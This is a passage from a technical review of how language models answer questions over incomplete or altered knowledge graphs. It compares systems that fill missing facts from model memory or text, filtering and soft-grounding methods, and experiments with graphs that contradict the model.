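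Wang and colleagues also checked whether strict scoring exaggerated the drops in score. They rescored the four models that received triples directly, accepting answers that matched the key in meaning but not in wording. No drop changed by more than 1 point, and missing facts near the answer still caused the largest drops.

Removing facts near the answer changed which system did better. With all the facts, giving Qwen2.5-7B the triples directly scored 85.3, against 79.5 for Think-on-Graph with the same model. After the removal, the direct prompt scored 64.0 and Think-on-Graph scored 68.1. A test with complete facts would therefore have favored the system that did worse when the key facts were missing. The main comparison doesn't include a run without any graph, so it doesn't show how much of either remaining score came from the model's memory, or whether the model would have done better without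 the damaged graph.

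## Filling missing facts from the model's memory

When a path through the graph is missing a fact, the model may be able to supply it from memory. *Generate-on-Graph* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2024) introduced a system in which the model writes the missing triple and continues reasoning from it. One example question is about the time zone of the area where Apple has its headquarters. The graph links Apple to Cupertino but lacks Cupertino's time zone, so the model writes (Cupertino, timezone, Pacific Standard Time) and uses it to answer.

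The system repeats three steps. The model first writes out what information is needed next. It then searches the graph around one entity and keeps the relations that look relevant. If the triples it finds don't contain the answer, it writes new ones, using context that a keyword search pulls from the triples found so far, such as those placing Cupertino in California and next to Palo Alto. The model writes several batches of triples and keeps the ones it rates most likely to be true.

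If a new triple names an entity that the search hasn't reached, the system has to match the name to an entry in the graph, which doesn't always work. *GenSPARQL* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds a similar step to a query language for graphs. The program matched 83 percent of the entities that three open models named, and only one match was wrong.

The model checks its own triples without an outside source, so the same error in its memory can produce a false triple and get it through the check. When asked for the mascot of Syracuse University's teams, the model wrote "Orangemen", a name for the teams, instead of Otto the Orange. The graph was complete, but the search had missed the answer, so a false triple was used in place of a fact that the graph contained. Even with complete graphs, GPT-3.5 wrote triples for about a fifth of the questions.

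*GPTKB v1.5* (2025) is a collection of 100 million triples that GPT-4.1 wrote from memory. An automated web check of 1,000 of them rated 75.5 percent true and 19.5 percent false, and a manual check of 100 found 75 percent true and 14 percent false. These figures give a rough idea of how often a strong model's memory produces false triples, but the rate could be different for facts that a graph lacks, which may be more obscure.

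### How much the written triples add

To test their system, Xu and colleagues deleted between 20 and 80 percent of the triples on each question's answer path. The table shows hit rates in percent on 1,000 questions from each set.

| Graph and system | CWQ, GPT-3.5 | WebQSP, GPT-3.5 | CWQ, GPT-4 | WebQSP, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No graph | 38.8 | 62.6 | 55.6 | 75.7 |
| 40% deleted, Think-on-Graph | 37.9 | 63.4 | 56.1 | 71.8 |
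| 40% deleted, Generate-on-Graph | 44.3 | 66.6 | 60.4 | 80.3 |
| Full graph, Generate-on-Graph | 55.7 | 78.7 | 75.2 | 84.4 |

Generate-on-Graph beats both the model alone and Think-on-Graph when 40 percent of the triples are deleted. When 80 percent are deleted, GPT-3.5 with Generate-on-Graph falls to 34.4 on CWQ and 56.5 on WebQSP, below its scores with no graph. When the gaps are that large, filling them from memory evidently works less well than answering from memory alone.

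The triples the model writes also explain little of Generate-on-Graph's lead over Think-on-Graph. When Xu and colleagues removed the writing step, the score on CWQ with 40 percent deleted fell only from 50.6 to 48.6. Elsewhere they report 49.2 for what appears to be the same full system, so the two-point drop may be mostly noise. Generate-on-Graph also leads by 8.5 points on CWQ with GPT-3.5 and the full graph, where few facts are missing. Most of its advantage probably comes from splitting the question into steps and searching more widely.

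*When Correct Edges Cannot Be Verified* (Kang, Fu and Zhao, 2026) reports a second test, which used the same deletion procedure at two levels, with 300 questions per question set at each level. All seven methods ran on Qwen2.5-7B, and those that needed text searched the same 6,040 Wikipedia articles. The table shows exact match in percent. Self-RAG has the model criticise the passages it retrieves, HippoRAG builds its own graph from the articles, and TGComplete is the paper's own system.

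| Method | CWQ, 20% deleted | CWQ, 40% deleted | WebQSP, 20% deleted | WebQSP, 40% deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 13.0 | 13.0 | 39.7 | 39.7 |
| Ordinary text retrieval | 7.7 | 7.7 | 33.7 | 33.7 |
| Self-RAG | not run | 4.0 | not run | 22.3 |
| HippoRAG | not run | 5.3 | not run | 22.0 |
| Think-on-Graph | 14.7 | 10.7 | 20.3 | 20.7 |
| Generate-on-Graph | 45.3 | 39.3 | 66.3 | 64.0 |
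| TGComplete | 45.0 | 38.3 | 68.0 | 68.3 |

An experiment by Kang and colleagues suggests that the high scores of the last two systems don't come from their handling of missing facts, as the paper claims. When a strict filter was applied to the triples that Generate-on-Graph wrote at the 40 percent level, it rejected 89 percent of them on CWQ and 77 percent on WebQSP, yet accuracy fell by only 0.7 and 2 points. The written triples therefore can't explain leads of 29 and 43 points over Think-on-Graph. The baseline may also have been set up badly, since Think-on-Graph is designed to fall back on memory but scored only half as high on WebQSP as the model alone.

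They also traced where the right answers came from. On CWQ, 66 percent of Generate-on-Graph's right answers could be reached through surviving triples, and 30.5 percent couldn't be reached through any triples, so the model must have supplied them directly. Only 3.4 percent depended on a triple the model wrote without a supporting passage. One of these correctly gave Australia's form of government as a constitutional monarchy. This method may understate the role of model-written triples, because a surviving path can lead to the right answer without matching the meaning of the question. The filter experiment is better evidence because it measured the effect of removing the model-written triples.

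### True triples without a source

A natural safeguard is to accept a triple written by the model only if some text supports it. Kang and colleagues tested whether such support reliably indicates that a triple is true. They knew which triples had been deleted, so they could check the model's additions against both the original graph and the Wikipedia articles.

At the 40 percent level, 2.6 percent of the triples that Generate-on-Graph added on CWQ and 13.5 percent on WebQSP exactly matched a deleted triple. These figures don't measure how many of the added triples were true, because a true triple doesn't match if its relation has a different name or if it wasn't among the deleted triples.

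Far fewer of the added triples had a source. A second model, DeepSeek-V3, judged that a passage supported 2.3 percent of them on CWQ and 3.5 percent on WebQSP. Low support is unsurprising if most of the triples are false, but most of the correct ones, meaning those that matched a deleted triple or one still in the graph, also lacked it. Across the two systems, question sets and deletion levels, 76 to 96 percent of the correct triples had no supporting article. To check each one, a program searched all 6,040 articles for any that contained both entity names, and DeepSeek-V3 judged whether the article supported the fact. The names "English" and "Cyprus", for instance, appeared together only in connection with James II of Cyprus, which doesn't show that people speak English in Cyprus.

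Kang and colleagues call this the provenance gap. A triple is correct if the fact is true and verifiable if a source confirms it, and most of the correct triples here were not verifiable. The case they examined most closely was the set of triples that Generate-on-Graph added on CWQ at the 40 percent level. About 4 percent of both the correct and the incorrect triples had a supporting passage, so support did not help separate true triples from false ones.

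They explain this by saying that most facts in a graph like Freebase never appear in text as a pair of names. That claim is broader than their evidence, which covers 6,040 articles and counts a fact only if a single article contains all of it. The missing facts might appear in tables, on other websites or across several articles. In *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale* (2026), human judges with access to web search found direct support for 94.5 percent of 200 model-written triples. Those triples are probably easier to find in text than Freebase's, because the model that wrote them didn't have to fill particular gaps in a database. Still, the contrast suggests that the share of facts found in text depends heavily on where one looks.

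### Adding only supported triples

TGComplete takes its candidate from text instead of the model's memory. When a path breaks off, it retrieves five passages about the entity and the missing relation, and the model extracts a possible answer. The system rejects the answer if the graph already gives a different value for a relation that should have only one, such as date of birth. (The list of such relations includes "spouse", so a second marriage could count as a conflict.) Otherwise it computes a score:

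score = 0.35 × *a* + 0.65 × *m*

Here *a* rises from 0 to 1 with the number of articles that mention both entities together, and *m* is the model's rating of whether the passages support the triple (1 for yes, 0.6 for unsure and 0 for no). The system adds the triple if the score is at least 0.5. Otherwise, it searches up to two more times, and if the score is still too low, it leaves the fact missing.

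The next table compares the two systems with 40 percent of the triples deleted.

| | CWQ, Generate-on-Graph | CWQ, TGComplete | WebQSP, Generate-on-Graph | WebQSP, TGComplete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triples added | 507 | 158 | 370 | 257 |
| Exact match with a deleted triple | 2.6% | 15.2% | 13.5% | 21.4% |
| Supported by a passage | 2.3% | 16.8% | 3.5% | 11.7% |

TGComplete adds fewer triples, and more of them match and have support. But according to DeepSeek-V3, at least five in six still have no support, which is a poor result for a policy of adding only supported triples. One reason is that the system relies on the verdict of Qwen2.5-7B, which Kang and colleagues found was too lenient with TGComplete's triples. Another is that an "unsure" verdict contributes 0.39 in the formula, so a triple can pass if the two names merely appear together in enough articles.

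The gain seems to come mostly from extracting candidate triples from articles rather than from filtering, which can't supply a source for a triple that has none. Applying TGComplete's filter to the triples Generate-on-Graph wrote raised the share of supported triples from 2.3 to 11.1 percent on CWQ but left it at 3.5 percent on WebQSP.

The policy takes about 1.6 times as long per question. It also rejects many correct triples, which made up 24 percent of rejections on CWQ and 50 percent on WebQSP. Both shares are higher than the percentage of added triples that match a deleted one. This probably doesn't show that the system discarded better triples than it kept, because "correct" also covers triples still in the graph, but the paper doesn't give both figures on the same basis. The paper also lists lower recall as a drawback, although its percentages imply that TGComplete restored more deleted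 triples than Generate-on-Graph (about 24 against 13 on CWQ, and 55 against 50 on WebQSP).

The two systems showed no statistically significant difference in answer accuracy, though a test of 300 questions could miss a real difference of several points. Two people checked 120 answers without knowing which system had produced them, and they could verify 6.7 percent of TGComplete's and 5 percent of Generate-on-Graph's. The policy makes some individual steps easier to audit, but users still can't verify most of the answers.

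### Predicting links from the rest of the graph

Explore-over-Graph, the system by El Khatib and Difallah that recovered part of the loss on damaged graphs, derives missing facts from patterns in the surviving triples and uses the language model only to choose among candidates.

To work out which relation to follow, the system first counts how often each relation occurs in the graph for each type of entity. Universities often have a chancellor, for example, so "has chancellor" is a candidate for any university, even one with no such triple. The system then uses ComplEx, a method that represents each entity and relation as a list of complex numbers and adjusts the numbers until true triples score highly. Given an entity and a relation, ComplEx can rank every entity in the graph as a possible answer, whether or not the graph already contains that link.

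The right relation is easier to find than the right entity. With 80 percent of the needed triples deleted, the model's choices included the right relation for 77 percent of WebQSP questions, almost as often as with the full graph. This fell to 11 percent when the model could choose only from relations still attached to the entity. On average, ComplEx ranked the right entity 2nd with the full graph, 15th with 40 percent deleted and 51st with 80 percent deleted.

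Link prediction matters much more to this system than writing triples does to Generate-on-Graph. Without link prediction, the WebQSP score at the 40 percent level fell from 77.6 to 62.0. Oddly, the score without it was higher at the 80 percent level (67.0), so the exact size of the effect is doubtful.

With GPT-4 and 40 percent of the triples deleted, Explore-over-Graph scored 83.5 on WebQSP and 64.7 on CWQ, 3 to 4 points above Generate-on-Graph. El Khatib and Difallah took the rival scores from the 2024 paper, but GPT-4 did about equally well without a graph in both papers, so the comparison seems fair. The 11-point lead with GPT-3.5 is less convincing. Without a graph, their version of GPT-3.5 scored 13 to 15 points higher than the older paper's version, which could explain the whole lead.

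A predicted link may be plausible but false. Link prediction also can't add entities that the graph lacks, though this means that every suggestion refers to an existing entry. *Joint Knowledge Base Completion and Question Answering by Combining Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar design, in which a small trained model predicts the missing triples, because a language model left to write them sometimes invented entities and relations that weren't in the graph.

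### Facts newer than the graph

Random deletion removes facts that were once in Freebase, many of which a model has probably seen in training. Real gaps also include events that happened after the graph's last update. Liu, Shao and colleagues (2025) built a set of 200 questions around such gaps in *Debate over Mixed-knowledge*. They took entities from WebQSP and CWQ, fetched current Wikipedia text about them and had a language model write questions about facts missing from Freebase. People then filtered and corrected the questions. Freebase lacks a whole entity for 38 of them and a relation for the other 162.

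For one question, the model has to name a film with Armie Hammer in its cast that is now on the National Film Registry, a US list of films to be preserved. Freebase links Hammer to *The Social Network* but doesn't record that the film is on the list.

Liu and colleagues propose a system with three agents. One searches the graph, one searches Wikipedia, and a judge compares their answers to each part of the question before deciding what to ask next. In the Hammer example, the graph agent found the film and the Wikipedia agent found its selection for the registry. Either search agent can use the model's memory if its search fails.

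With DeepSeek-V3, the debate system answered 84.5 percent of the new questions correctly. Generate-on-Graph scored 49.5 percent, slightly less than the 51 percent that the model scored by reasoning without a graph. On a sample of 100 of the questions, GPT-4o scored 45 percent with Generate-on-Graph and 58 percent alone. Writing triples from memory evidently doesn't help with recent facts, and it may interfere with the model's own knowledge. Liu and colleagues also report that their graph agent alone beat Generate-on-Graph. When its search fails, the agent answers that part of the question directly from memory instead of writing the missing fact as a triple.

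The debate system's large lead over Generate-on-Graph may come partly from its text agent, which searches Wikipedia, the source of the questions. Generate-on-Graph had no access to Wikipedia. On randomly damaged graphs, where Wikipedia gives less of an advantage, the debate system led by only 1.6 points on CWQ and 3.6 on WebQSP. The large lead is therefore good evidence for adding an up-to-date source, but weaker evidence for the debate itself.

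### Why no filter can be perfect

Generate-on-Graph adds any triple that passes the model's own check, while TGComplete rejects most triples it can't support. Li and Song (2026), in *Grounding LLM Reasoning under Incomplete Graph Evidence*, prove that no such rule can avoid both accepting false triples and rejecting true ones if it uses only the retrieved evidence.

Their example is a CWQ question about when the team with the mascot Lou Seal last won the World Series. Suppose the graph links Lou Seal to the San Francisco Giants but has no triple about the championship, and the model proposes 2014. The retrieved evidence would be the same whether the Giants last won in 2014 or in another year, because the graph would lack the championship triple in either case.

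A hard filter either keeps a candidate answer or rejects it. Its input is the same in both worlds, so its decision must be the same. It therefore either keeps 2014 and accepts a false answer in the second world, or rejects 2014 and loses a true answer in the first. Deciding at random doesn't help, because to be right every time the filter would have to keep the answer with certainty in the first world and reject it with certainty in the second. A better search algorithm or a stronger model can't help either if it works from the same evidence.

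The theorem rules out a perfect filter, but a filter could still be right nearly all the time. The theorem doesn't apply to relations for which the graph is known to be complete. If a graph lists every capital city, a missing triple shows that a city isn't a capital. A system can also avoid the problem by getting more evidence, as the debate system does when it consults Wikipedia.

When a graph is incomplete, a filter that requires a complete path can discard many right answers. If only one path leads to the right answer, and each of its *k* triples is present with probability *c*, independently of the others, the filter can keep that answer at most *c*^*k* of the time. For a four-hop question with a fifth of the triples missing, that limit is 41 percent.

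### Soft grounding

Instead of keeping or rejecting candidates, a system can adjust their probabilities. Li and Song call this soft grounding. It needs three ingredients:

- *P*(*i*) is the probability that the model gives candidate *i* before it sees the graph.
- *E*(*i*), the energy, measures how badly candidate *i* fits the retrieved evidence. A well-supported candidate has an energy near 0.
- λ (lambda) is a number, zero or greater, that sets how much weight the graph gets.

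(In the paper, a candidate is a whole chain of reasoning steps, but the mathematics is the same for single answers.)

The aim is a new set of probabilities *Q* that fits the graph without moving further from the model's own view than necessary. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far *Q* has moved from *P*:

KL(*Q*‖*P*) = Σ *Q*(*i*) ln [*Q*(*i*) / *P*(*i*)]

It is zero when the two are identical and positive otherwise. Soft grounding chooses the *Q* that minimises λ times the expected energy plus this divergence:

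λ Σ *Q*(*i*)*E*(*i*) + Σ *Q*(*i*) ln [*Q*(*i*) / *P*(*i*)]

Because λ*E*(*i*) equals −ln *e*^(−λ*E*(*i*)), the two sums combine into one:

Σ *Q*(*i*) ln [*Q*(*i*) / (*P*(*i*) *e*^(−λ*E*(*i*)))]

This looks like another KL divergence, except that the terms *P*(*i*) *e*^(−λ*E*(*i*)) don't generally add up to 1. Let *Z* be their total, and divide each by *Z* to get a proper set of probabilities:

*Q*\*(*i*) = *P*(*i*) *e*^(−λ*E*(*i*)) / *Z*

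The quantity to minimise then becomes KL(*Q*‖*Q*\*) − ln *Z*. The second term doesn't depend on *Q*, and the first reaches its minimum of zero only when *Q* equals *Q*\*. So the best *Q* is proportional to *P* *e*^(−λ*E*). This formula reduces each candidate's original probability according to how badly the candidate fits the graph, then rescales the results.

Suppose a model gives three answers probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the graph supports only the second. The second answer has an energy of 0 and the others have an energy of 1. Setting λ = 1 multiplies the probability of each unsupported answer by *e*^(−1), or about 0.37. The three weights are then 0.221, 0.300 and 0.037, which add up to 0.558. Dividing by that total gives the supported answer a probability of about 0.54.

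| λ | First answer | Second answer (supported) | Third answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| ln 2 ≈ 0.69 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.08 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.54 | 0.07 |
| 3 | 0.09 | 0.90 | 0.01 |

The two answers tie when 0.6*e*^(−λ) = 0.3, or λ = ln 2, and the supported answer leads for any larger λ. In general, the supported answer overtakes a rival when λ times the difference in energy exceeds the natural logarithm of the ratio of the rival's original probability to its own. The graph therefore needs more weight when the model is more confident in the rival. If the model had favoured the first answer over the second by 99 to 1, λ would have to exceed ln 99, or about 4.6.

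As λ grows, the probability of unsupported answers approaches zero and soft grounding becomes a hard filter. The same happens at any positive λ if unsupported answers have infinite energy, because their weight is then zero. Li and Song therefore cap the penalty for missing support at a finite value and reserve higher penalties for answers that the graph contradicts. A true answer missing from the graph then keeps some probability, and a further search could still confirm it.

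### What the theory leaves open

The main thing missing is a way to set λ. In the example, any value above ln 2 changes the model's answer from the first to the second. This corrects an error if the graph is right, but introduces one if the first answer was right. Raising λ therefore tends to increase both *r* and *h* in the net-gain condition, and the formula doesn't determine which effect will be larger.

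A larger λ also makes errors in the graph more harmful. If a retrieval mistake produced the support for the second answer, that mistake shifts 0.24 of the total probability at λ = 1 and 0.60 at λ = 3. Li and Song prove a general limit on such shifts, which also rises with λ.

They suggest using a larger λ when the evidence covers more of the relevant facts, but they give no way to measure coverage and ran no experiments. A developer could choose λ by testing several values on questions with known answers. The best value would depend on how often the graph was right on those questions, and it might not suit another graph or a stronger model. Another approach is to train the model to recognise when a lookup has failed (covered under "Training a model to look facts up and fall back when the lookup fails").

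The other inputs are uncertain too. The formula takes the model's probabilities as given, but Guo and colleagues found that a model can be confidently wrong. If the right answer isn't among the candidates, no value of λ can add it. The energies measure agreement with the graph, and the graph may be wrong. We therefore can't read the supported answer's score of 0.54 as a 54 percent chance of being right unless someone has checked such scores against real outcomes.

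A single λ may also be too crude for a whole graph. A graph might list nearly every capital city but few people's siblings, so a missing triple would be strong evidence against an answer about capitals and almost none against one about siblings.

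## Graphs that contradict the model

When a graph contradicts what a model learned in training, the model has to choose between them. Suppose a hospital's graph gives a different maximum dose for a drug from the one the model learned. The model should follow the graph if the hospital has updated its guidance but not if someone mistyped the number, and the triple looks the same in both cases.

Researchers who study such conflicts measure both faithfulness and truth, and often confuse them. An answer is faithful to the context if it agrees with the supplied facts, and true if it agrees with the world. It can't be both when the graph is false, so the researcher has to decide which counts as success. Wu, Wu and Zou (2024), in *ClashEval*, planted false answers in documents and counted a model as failing when it gave up a right answer for a planted one, which GPT-4o did 61 percent of the time.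 Dell’Oro, in *Measuring Contextual Adherence in LLM-based Reasoning over Knowledge Graphs*, a 2026 master's thesis at the Politecnico di Milano, adapted the method to graphs but ranked systems by how often they gave the planted answer.

### Four altered graphs

Dell'Oro used 1,462 test questions from WebQSP, each with its own portion of Freebase. A program replaced the name of every correct answer throughout that portion, so the triples consistently supported the false answer. Dell'Oro made four versions this way. The examples come from the instructions to the language model that invented most of the new names.

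| Version | Names and things | Example for Benjamin Franklin | Years | Numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slight | Something similar | Thomas Washington | ± 3 | × 1.5 |
| Significant | Something real but quite different | Yi Zhou | ± 30 | × 3 |
| Comical | A joke version | Benjamjam Franklerford | ± 100 | × 50 |
| Incomprehensible | An eight-character code | (random-looking characters) | ± 100 | × 50 |

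Only 43 questions ask for a year or a number, so the results mostly concern names.

A final answer follows the graph if it matches an altered answer, resists the graph if it matches an original one, and counts as incorrect otherwise. With the unaltered graph, an answer that follows the graph is correct. GPT-4.1-nano wrote the final answers for all the questions, and the larger GPT-4.1 wrote them for a subset of 86.

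### How constrained decoding works

Besides RoG and Think-on-Graph, Dell'Oro tested Graph-Constrained Reasoning (GCR), which Luo, Zhao and colleagues introduced in *Graph-constrained Reasoning* (2024). GCR makes it impossible to plan a chain of relations that the graph doesn't contain, which RoG can do because it plans the chain before searching for it.

A program first collects every path of up to two hops from the topic entity and writes each one out as text. It stores them in a prefix tree, in which paths that begin the same way share a branch until they diverge. A small fine-tuned model then writes a path one token at a time. Normally a model could choose any token in its vocabulary. GCR multiplies the probability of each token by 1 if it continues a stored path and by 0 if it doesn't:

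*P*(path) = ∏ *P*(*w*ᵢ | question, earlier tokens) × *C*(*w*ᵢ | earlier tokens)

Here *w*ᵢ is the token at position *i*, and *C* is the 1 or 0 from the prefix tree. One question is where the American football player JaMarcus Russell is from. Without the constraint, the model wrote a path giving his place of birth as Tampa. The constraint set the probability of "Tampa" to zero because the graph's only continuation was Mobile.

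The constraint applies only to the path. The small model then writes a candidate answer freely, and GCR runs this process in parallel to get ten paths. A larger model reads them all and gives the final answer, also unconstrained.

Luo and colleagues call this reasoning with "zero hallucination", meaning that every path exists in the graph. They assume the graph is true. If a program had changed Mobile to another name, the prefix tree would have forced the model to write that name instead.

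A path can also exist in the graph without supporting the answer. Asked who Niall Ferguson's wife is, GCR went from Ferguson to his son Thomas and from Thomas to his parent Ayaan Hirsi Ali. The answer is right, but the path shows only that she and Ferguson have a child together. Still, the constraint helps keep paths in the graph. When Luo and colleagues removed it, the hit rate on CWQ hardly changed, but only 48 percent of the right answers came with a path that was in the graph.

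### How often the systems followed the graph

The table shows the percentage of all questions on which the final answer followed the graph.

| System and final model | Unaltered | Slight | Significant | Comical | Incomprehensible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCR, GPT-4.1-nano | 87 | 64 | 52 | 63 | 24 |
| RoG, GPT-4.1-nano | 80 | 50 | 39 | 42 | 7 |
| GCR, GPT-4.1 | 88 | 60 | 57 | 62 | 41 |
| RoG, GPT-4.1 | 91 | 42 | 40 | 42 | 14 |

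Even a slight change made both systems follow the graph much less often, and meaningless codes had by far the largest effect. But the models followed the jokes at least as often as the significant changes, which Dell'Oro doesn't explain. One possible reason is that a joke version often resembles the original name, while a significant change replaces it with an unrelated one. Another is that some of the alterations were faulty. About a third of the questions ask for a place, but the thesis prints the same instructions for places as for people, including a request for a first and last name. If Dell'Oro used them as printed, some cities may have been given people's names, especially in the significant version.

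Missing paths explain little of the decline. RoG's planner writes only relations and never receives the altered names, so the share of questions for which it found a correct path stayed at 87 percent in every version. GCR's small model does receive the names, and its share fell from 95 percent with the unaltered graph to 85 percent with codes. When Dell'Oro counted only questions with a correct path, GCR with GPT-4.1-nano followed the graph only 70 percent of the time after slight changes and 28 percent with codes.

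The model's own knowledge also seems to explain less than one might expect. If the model had rejected altered facts because it knew the original ones, it should have followed the graph less often on questions it could answer alone. With GCR and slight changes, GPT-4.1-nano followed the graph on 72 percent of those questions and on 67 percent of the questions it had answered wrongly alone. With codes, both figures were 28 percent. How odd the new name looked probably mattered more than whether the model knew the original.

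### What accounts for the gap between the systems

GCR's lead over RoG is probably not due to its paths always existing. When RoG plans a chain that isn't in the graph, its search returns nothing, so no false path enters the prompt. When Dell'Oro looked only at questions with a correct path, GCR also led by 14 points after slight changes.

A more likely reason is the amount of evidence for the altered answer. About six in ten of GCR's paths led to an altered answer, so the strange name often appeared several times in the final model's prompt. Only about half of RoG's chains were correct. GCR's prompt also puts the instructions after the paths, while RoG's puts them before. Dell'Oro didn't test these differences separately.

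Think-on-Graph almost never followed an altered graph, but this result is hard to interpret. It found no path for more than three quarters of the questions with GPT-4.1-nano and about half with GPT-4.1. Even when it found a path in the unaltered graph, GPT-4.1-nano was right only 29 percent of the time, half its score without a graph. That suggests a problem with how the system ran. Its prompt also included an instruction to use the triples "and your knowledge", whereas the other two systems had strict prompts. Dell'Oro left Think-on-Graph out of the main comparison.

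### The same answers judged by truth

The next table covers questions that GPT-4.1-nano answered correctly on its own and for which the system found a path to the altered answer. The figures are percentages.

| System and final answer | Slight | Significant | Comical | Incomprehensible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCR, altered answer | 72 | 59 | 69 | 28 |
| GCR, original answer | 11 | 13 | 12 | 28 |
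| GCR, neither | 17 | 28 | 19 | 44 |
| RoG, altered answer | 57 | 46 | 50 | 8 |
| RoG, original answer | 26 | 24 | 31 | 50 |
| RoG, neither | 17 | 30 | 19 | 42 |

GCR is more faithful than RoG in every version, but RoG does better on truth because it kept about twice as many right answers. After a slight change, GCR kept only 11 percent of its right answers, so *h* in the net-gain condition was 0.89. Pham Van and Tran's plausible but wrong triples did similar damage to two open models that were free to use their memory.

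Dell'Oro's prompts told the model to answer "based solely on the reasoning paths" and warned that the answer might seem incorrect or incomprehensible. A model that repeated a false name was therefore following instructions, which doesn't show that it believed the name. The answers in the "neither" rows fail on both accuracy and following the prompt, since the model gave up a right answer without adopting the graph's. Some of them may be right answers in words that the scoring program didn't recognise.

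### How much weight the thesis can bear

Dell'Oro checked 100 answers that the scoring program had marked wrong when the models had no graph, and found that 44 were valid. If that rate is typical, GPT-4.1-nano's score without a graph should have been about 76 percent, not 58, and the unaltered graph helped much less than the scores suggest. The model could then also answer many of the questions it was marked as getting wrong alone. Misclassifying those questions would narrow any difference between the two groups but wouldn't reverse it, so the scoring probably doesn't explain the weak role of memory.

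The thesis also covers only one question set, two working systems and two models from the same family. The results for GPT-4.1 have margins of error of about 10 points, which is too wide to show whether a stronger model follows a false graph more or less often. Comparisons with *ClashEval* also need care, because Dell'Oro attributes Claude Opus's figure of 31 percent to GPT-4o.

The large differences for GPT-4.1-nano are more secure, with margins of only 2 or 3 points. They show that a strict prompt and a correct path don't guarantee that a model will follow the graph, and that an unreadable name makes it much less likely to. The explanations for these results are much less certain. (Other experiments use a counterfactual version of the YAGO graph, covered under "Training a model to look facts up and fall back when the lookup fails".)

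### Random errors and longer answers

Sui, He and colleagues (2025), in *Can Knowledge Graphs Make Large Language Models More Trustworthy?*, judged answers only on whether they were true. The questions in their test, OKGQA, require a paragraph instead of a name, such as a description of Einstein's contributions to physics or an explanation of why Nixon chose to resign. The facts come from DBpedia, a public graph built largely from Wikipedia.

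FActScore is the share of a paragraph's claims that Wikipedia supports. A language model splits the paragraph into single claims and checks each one. GPT-4o scored 55 percent without a graph, 73 percent with separate triples and about 75 percent with either paths or a connected subgraph. Four smaller models gained about 20 points from subgraphs. FActScore may favour the graph, because DBpedia also draws on Wikipedia. GPT-4o's score on a second measure, which checks claims with Google searches, rose less, from 82 to 91 percent.

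Sui and colleagues then damaged a growing share of the graph's links in four ways:

- swapping the relations of two links
- replacing a relation with a similar but wrong one
- redirecting a link to a different entity
- deleting a link.

When about half the links were damaged, giving the model triples or paths led to worse results than step-by-step reasoning without a graph. When the damage consisted of similar but wrong relations, the graph helped only until about 40 percent of the links were damaged. Connected subgraphs were the least affected by damage.

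This tolerance is consistent with Dell'Oro's results, because Dell'Oro changed the one fact that decided the answer, while random damage often misses the facts a question needs. A false triple may also spoil only one claim in a paragraph. Some random damage, such as wholly unrelated subgraphs, is easy to ignore, and deleted links leave gaps instead of false facts. The 50 percent limit therefore describes average accuracy under random errors and gives little assurance that any particular answer is correct. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *RAG Safety* that deliberately inserted false triples can sharply lower accuracy.

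### When text and graph disagree

A prompt can also contain a graph fact and a passage that contradicts it. *Exploring Knowledge Conflicts for Faithful LLM Reasoning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests this case with ConflictQA, a dataset built from WebQSP and CWQ. It has 802 one-hop questions that either source is enough to answer and 430 multi-hop questions that require both. The researchers used GPT-4o to generate plausible wrong answers, which they put into either the triples or the text. They warned the model in the prompt that the sources might conflict.

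ConflictQA scores answers on whether they are true, but nothing in the prompt establishes which source is right, so a model can rely only on its memory and its sense of what is plausible. The table shows exact-match percentages on the one-hop questions for four of the 12 models.

| Model | Sources agree | Triples wrong | Text wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 76 | 8 | 52 |
| GPT-4o | 85 | 33 | 47 |
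| GPT-5.1 | 87 | 32 | 52 |
| o3-mini | 87 | 38 | 53 |

All 12 models did worse when the triples were wrong, so on these questions they favoured the graph. They may have favoured the triples only because they were short and direct, since the prompts held about two triples and several hundred tokens of text. A test with one-sentence passages could separate the two explanations.

Exact match also exaggerates how often the models were misled. When asked where Richard Nixon died, GPT-4o named both New York City, from the triple, and Los Angeles, from the false text. Giving both answers is a reasonable response to an unresolved conflict, but it scores zero on exact match. With wrong triples, GPT-4o's F1, which gives partial credit, was 54, well above its exact match of 33. If all the partial credit came from answers like this, GPT-4o gave both answers to about a third of the questions.

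The preference for triples is much less clear on multi-hop questions. Zhao and colleagues report that wrong triples did more harm than wrong text on these questions too, at least to models not built for reasoning. But wrong text lowered exact-match scores by more points for 10 of the 12 models. The starting scores differ too much for a clean comparison.

The order of the sources and the prompt both affect which source a model trusts. Putting the correct source first raised Qwen3-8B's F1 by 20 points when the triples were wrong, but lowered DeepSeek-V3.2's by 8. Reasoning models were less sensitive to order. Asking for step-by-step reasoning helped 11 of the 12 models when the triples were wrong. When the text was wrong, it helped the stronger models and hurt some weaker ones. The models often justified trusting the text by citing its detail, as GPT-4o did when step-by-step reasoning led it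 to choose Los Angeles in the Nixon example. Some of the improvement with wrong triples may therefore have come from models trusting the text more, since the text happened to be right.

### Listing the candidates before choosing

Zhao and colleagues propose a remedy called XoT (explanation-based thinking). The model first lists every candidate answer with a short explanation, without judging any of them. In response to a second prompt, it then compares the explanations and chooses an answer. In the Nixon example, this led GPT-4o to the right answer.

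The next table compares exact match on the one-hop questions with the direct prompt and with XoT.

| Model | Triples wrong, direct | Triples wrong, XoT | Text wrong, direct | Text wrong, XoT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 8 | 13 | 52 | 22 |
| Open-Mistral-7B | 13 | 9 | 47 | 18 |
| GPT-3.5 | 36 | 40 | 44 | 40 |
| GPT-4o | 33 | 43 | 47 | 42 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking | 33 | 37 | 40 | 37 |
| o3-mini | 38 | 40 | 53 | 39 |

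XoT helped five of the six models when the triples were wrong and hurt all six when the text was wrong. Only GPT-4o's average over the two cases improved, by 3 points. With XoT, the four stronger models scored almost the same in both cases, which suggests that the method removed their preference for triples without making them much better at recognising the false source.

The multi-hop results are better. GPT-4o's exact-match score rose from 34 to 43 percent with wrong triples and from 44 to 47 percent with wrong text. All six models improved with wrong triples, but with wrong text, Qwen3-8B lost 23 points and Open-Mistral-7B lost 15.

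## Training a model to look facts up and fall back when the lookup fails

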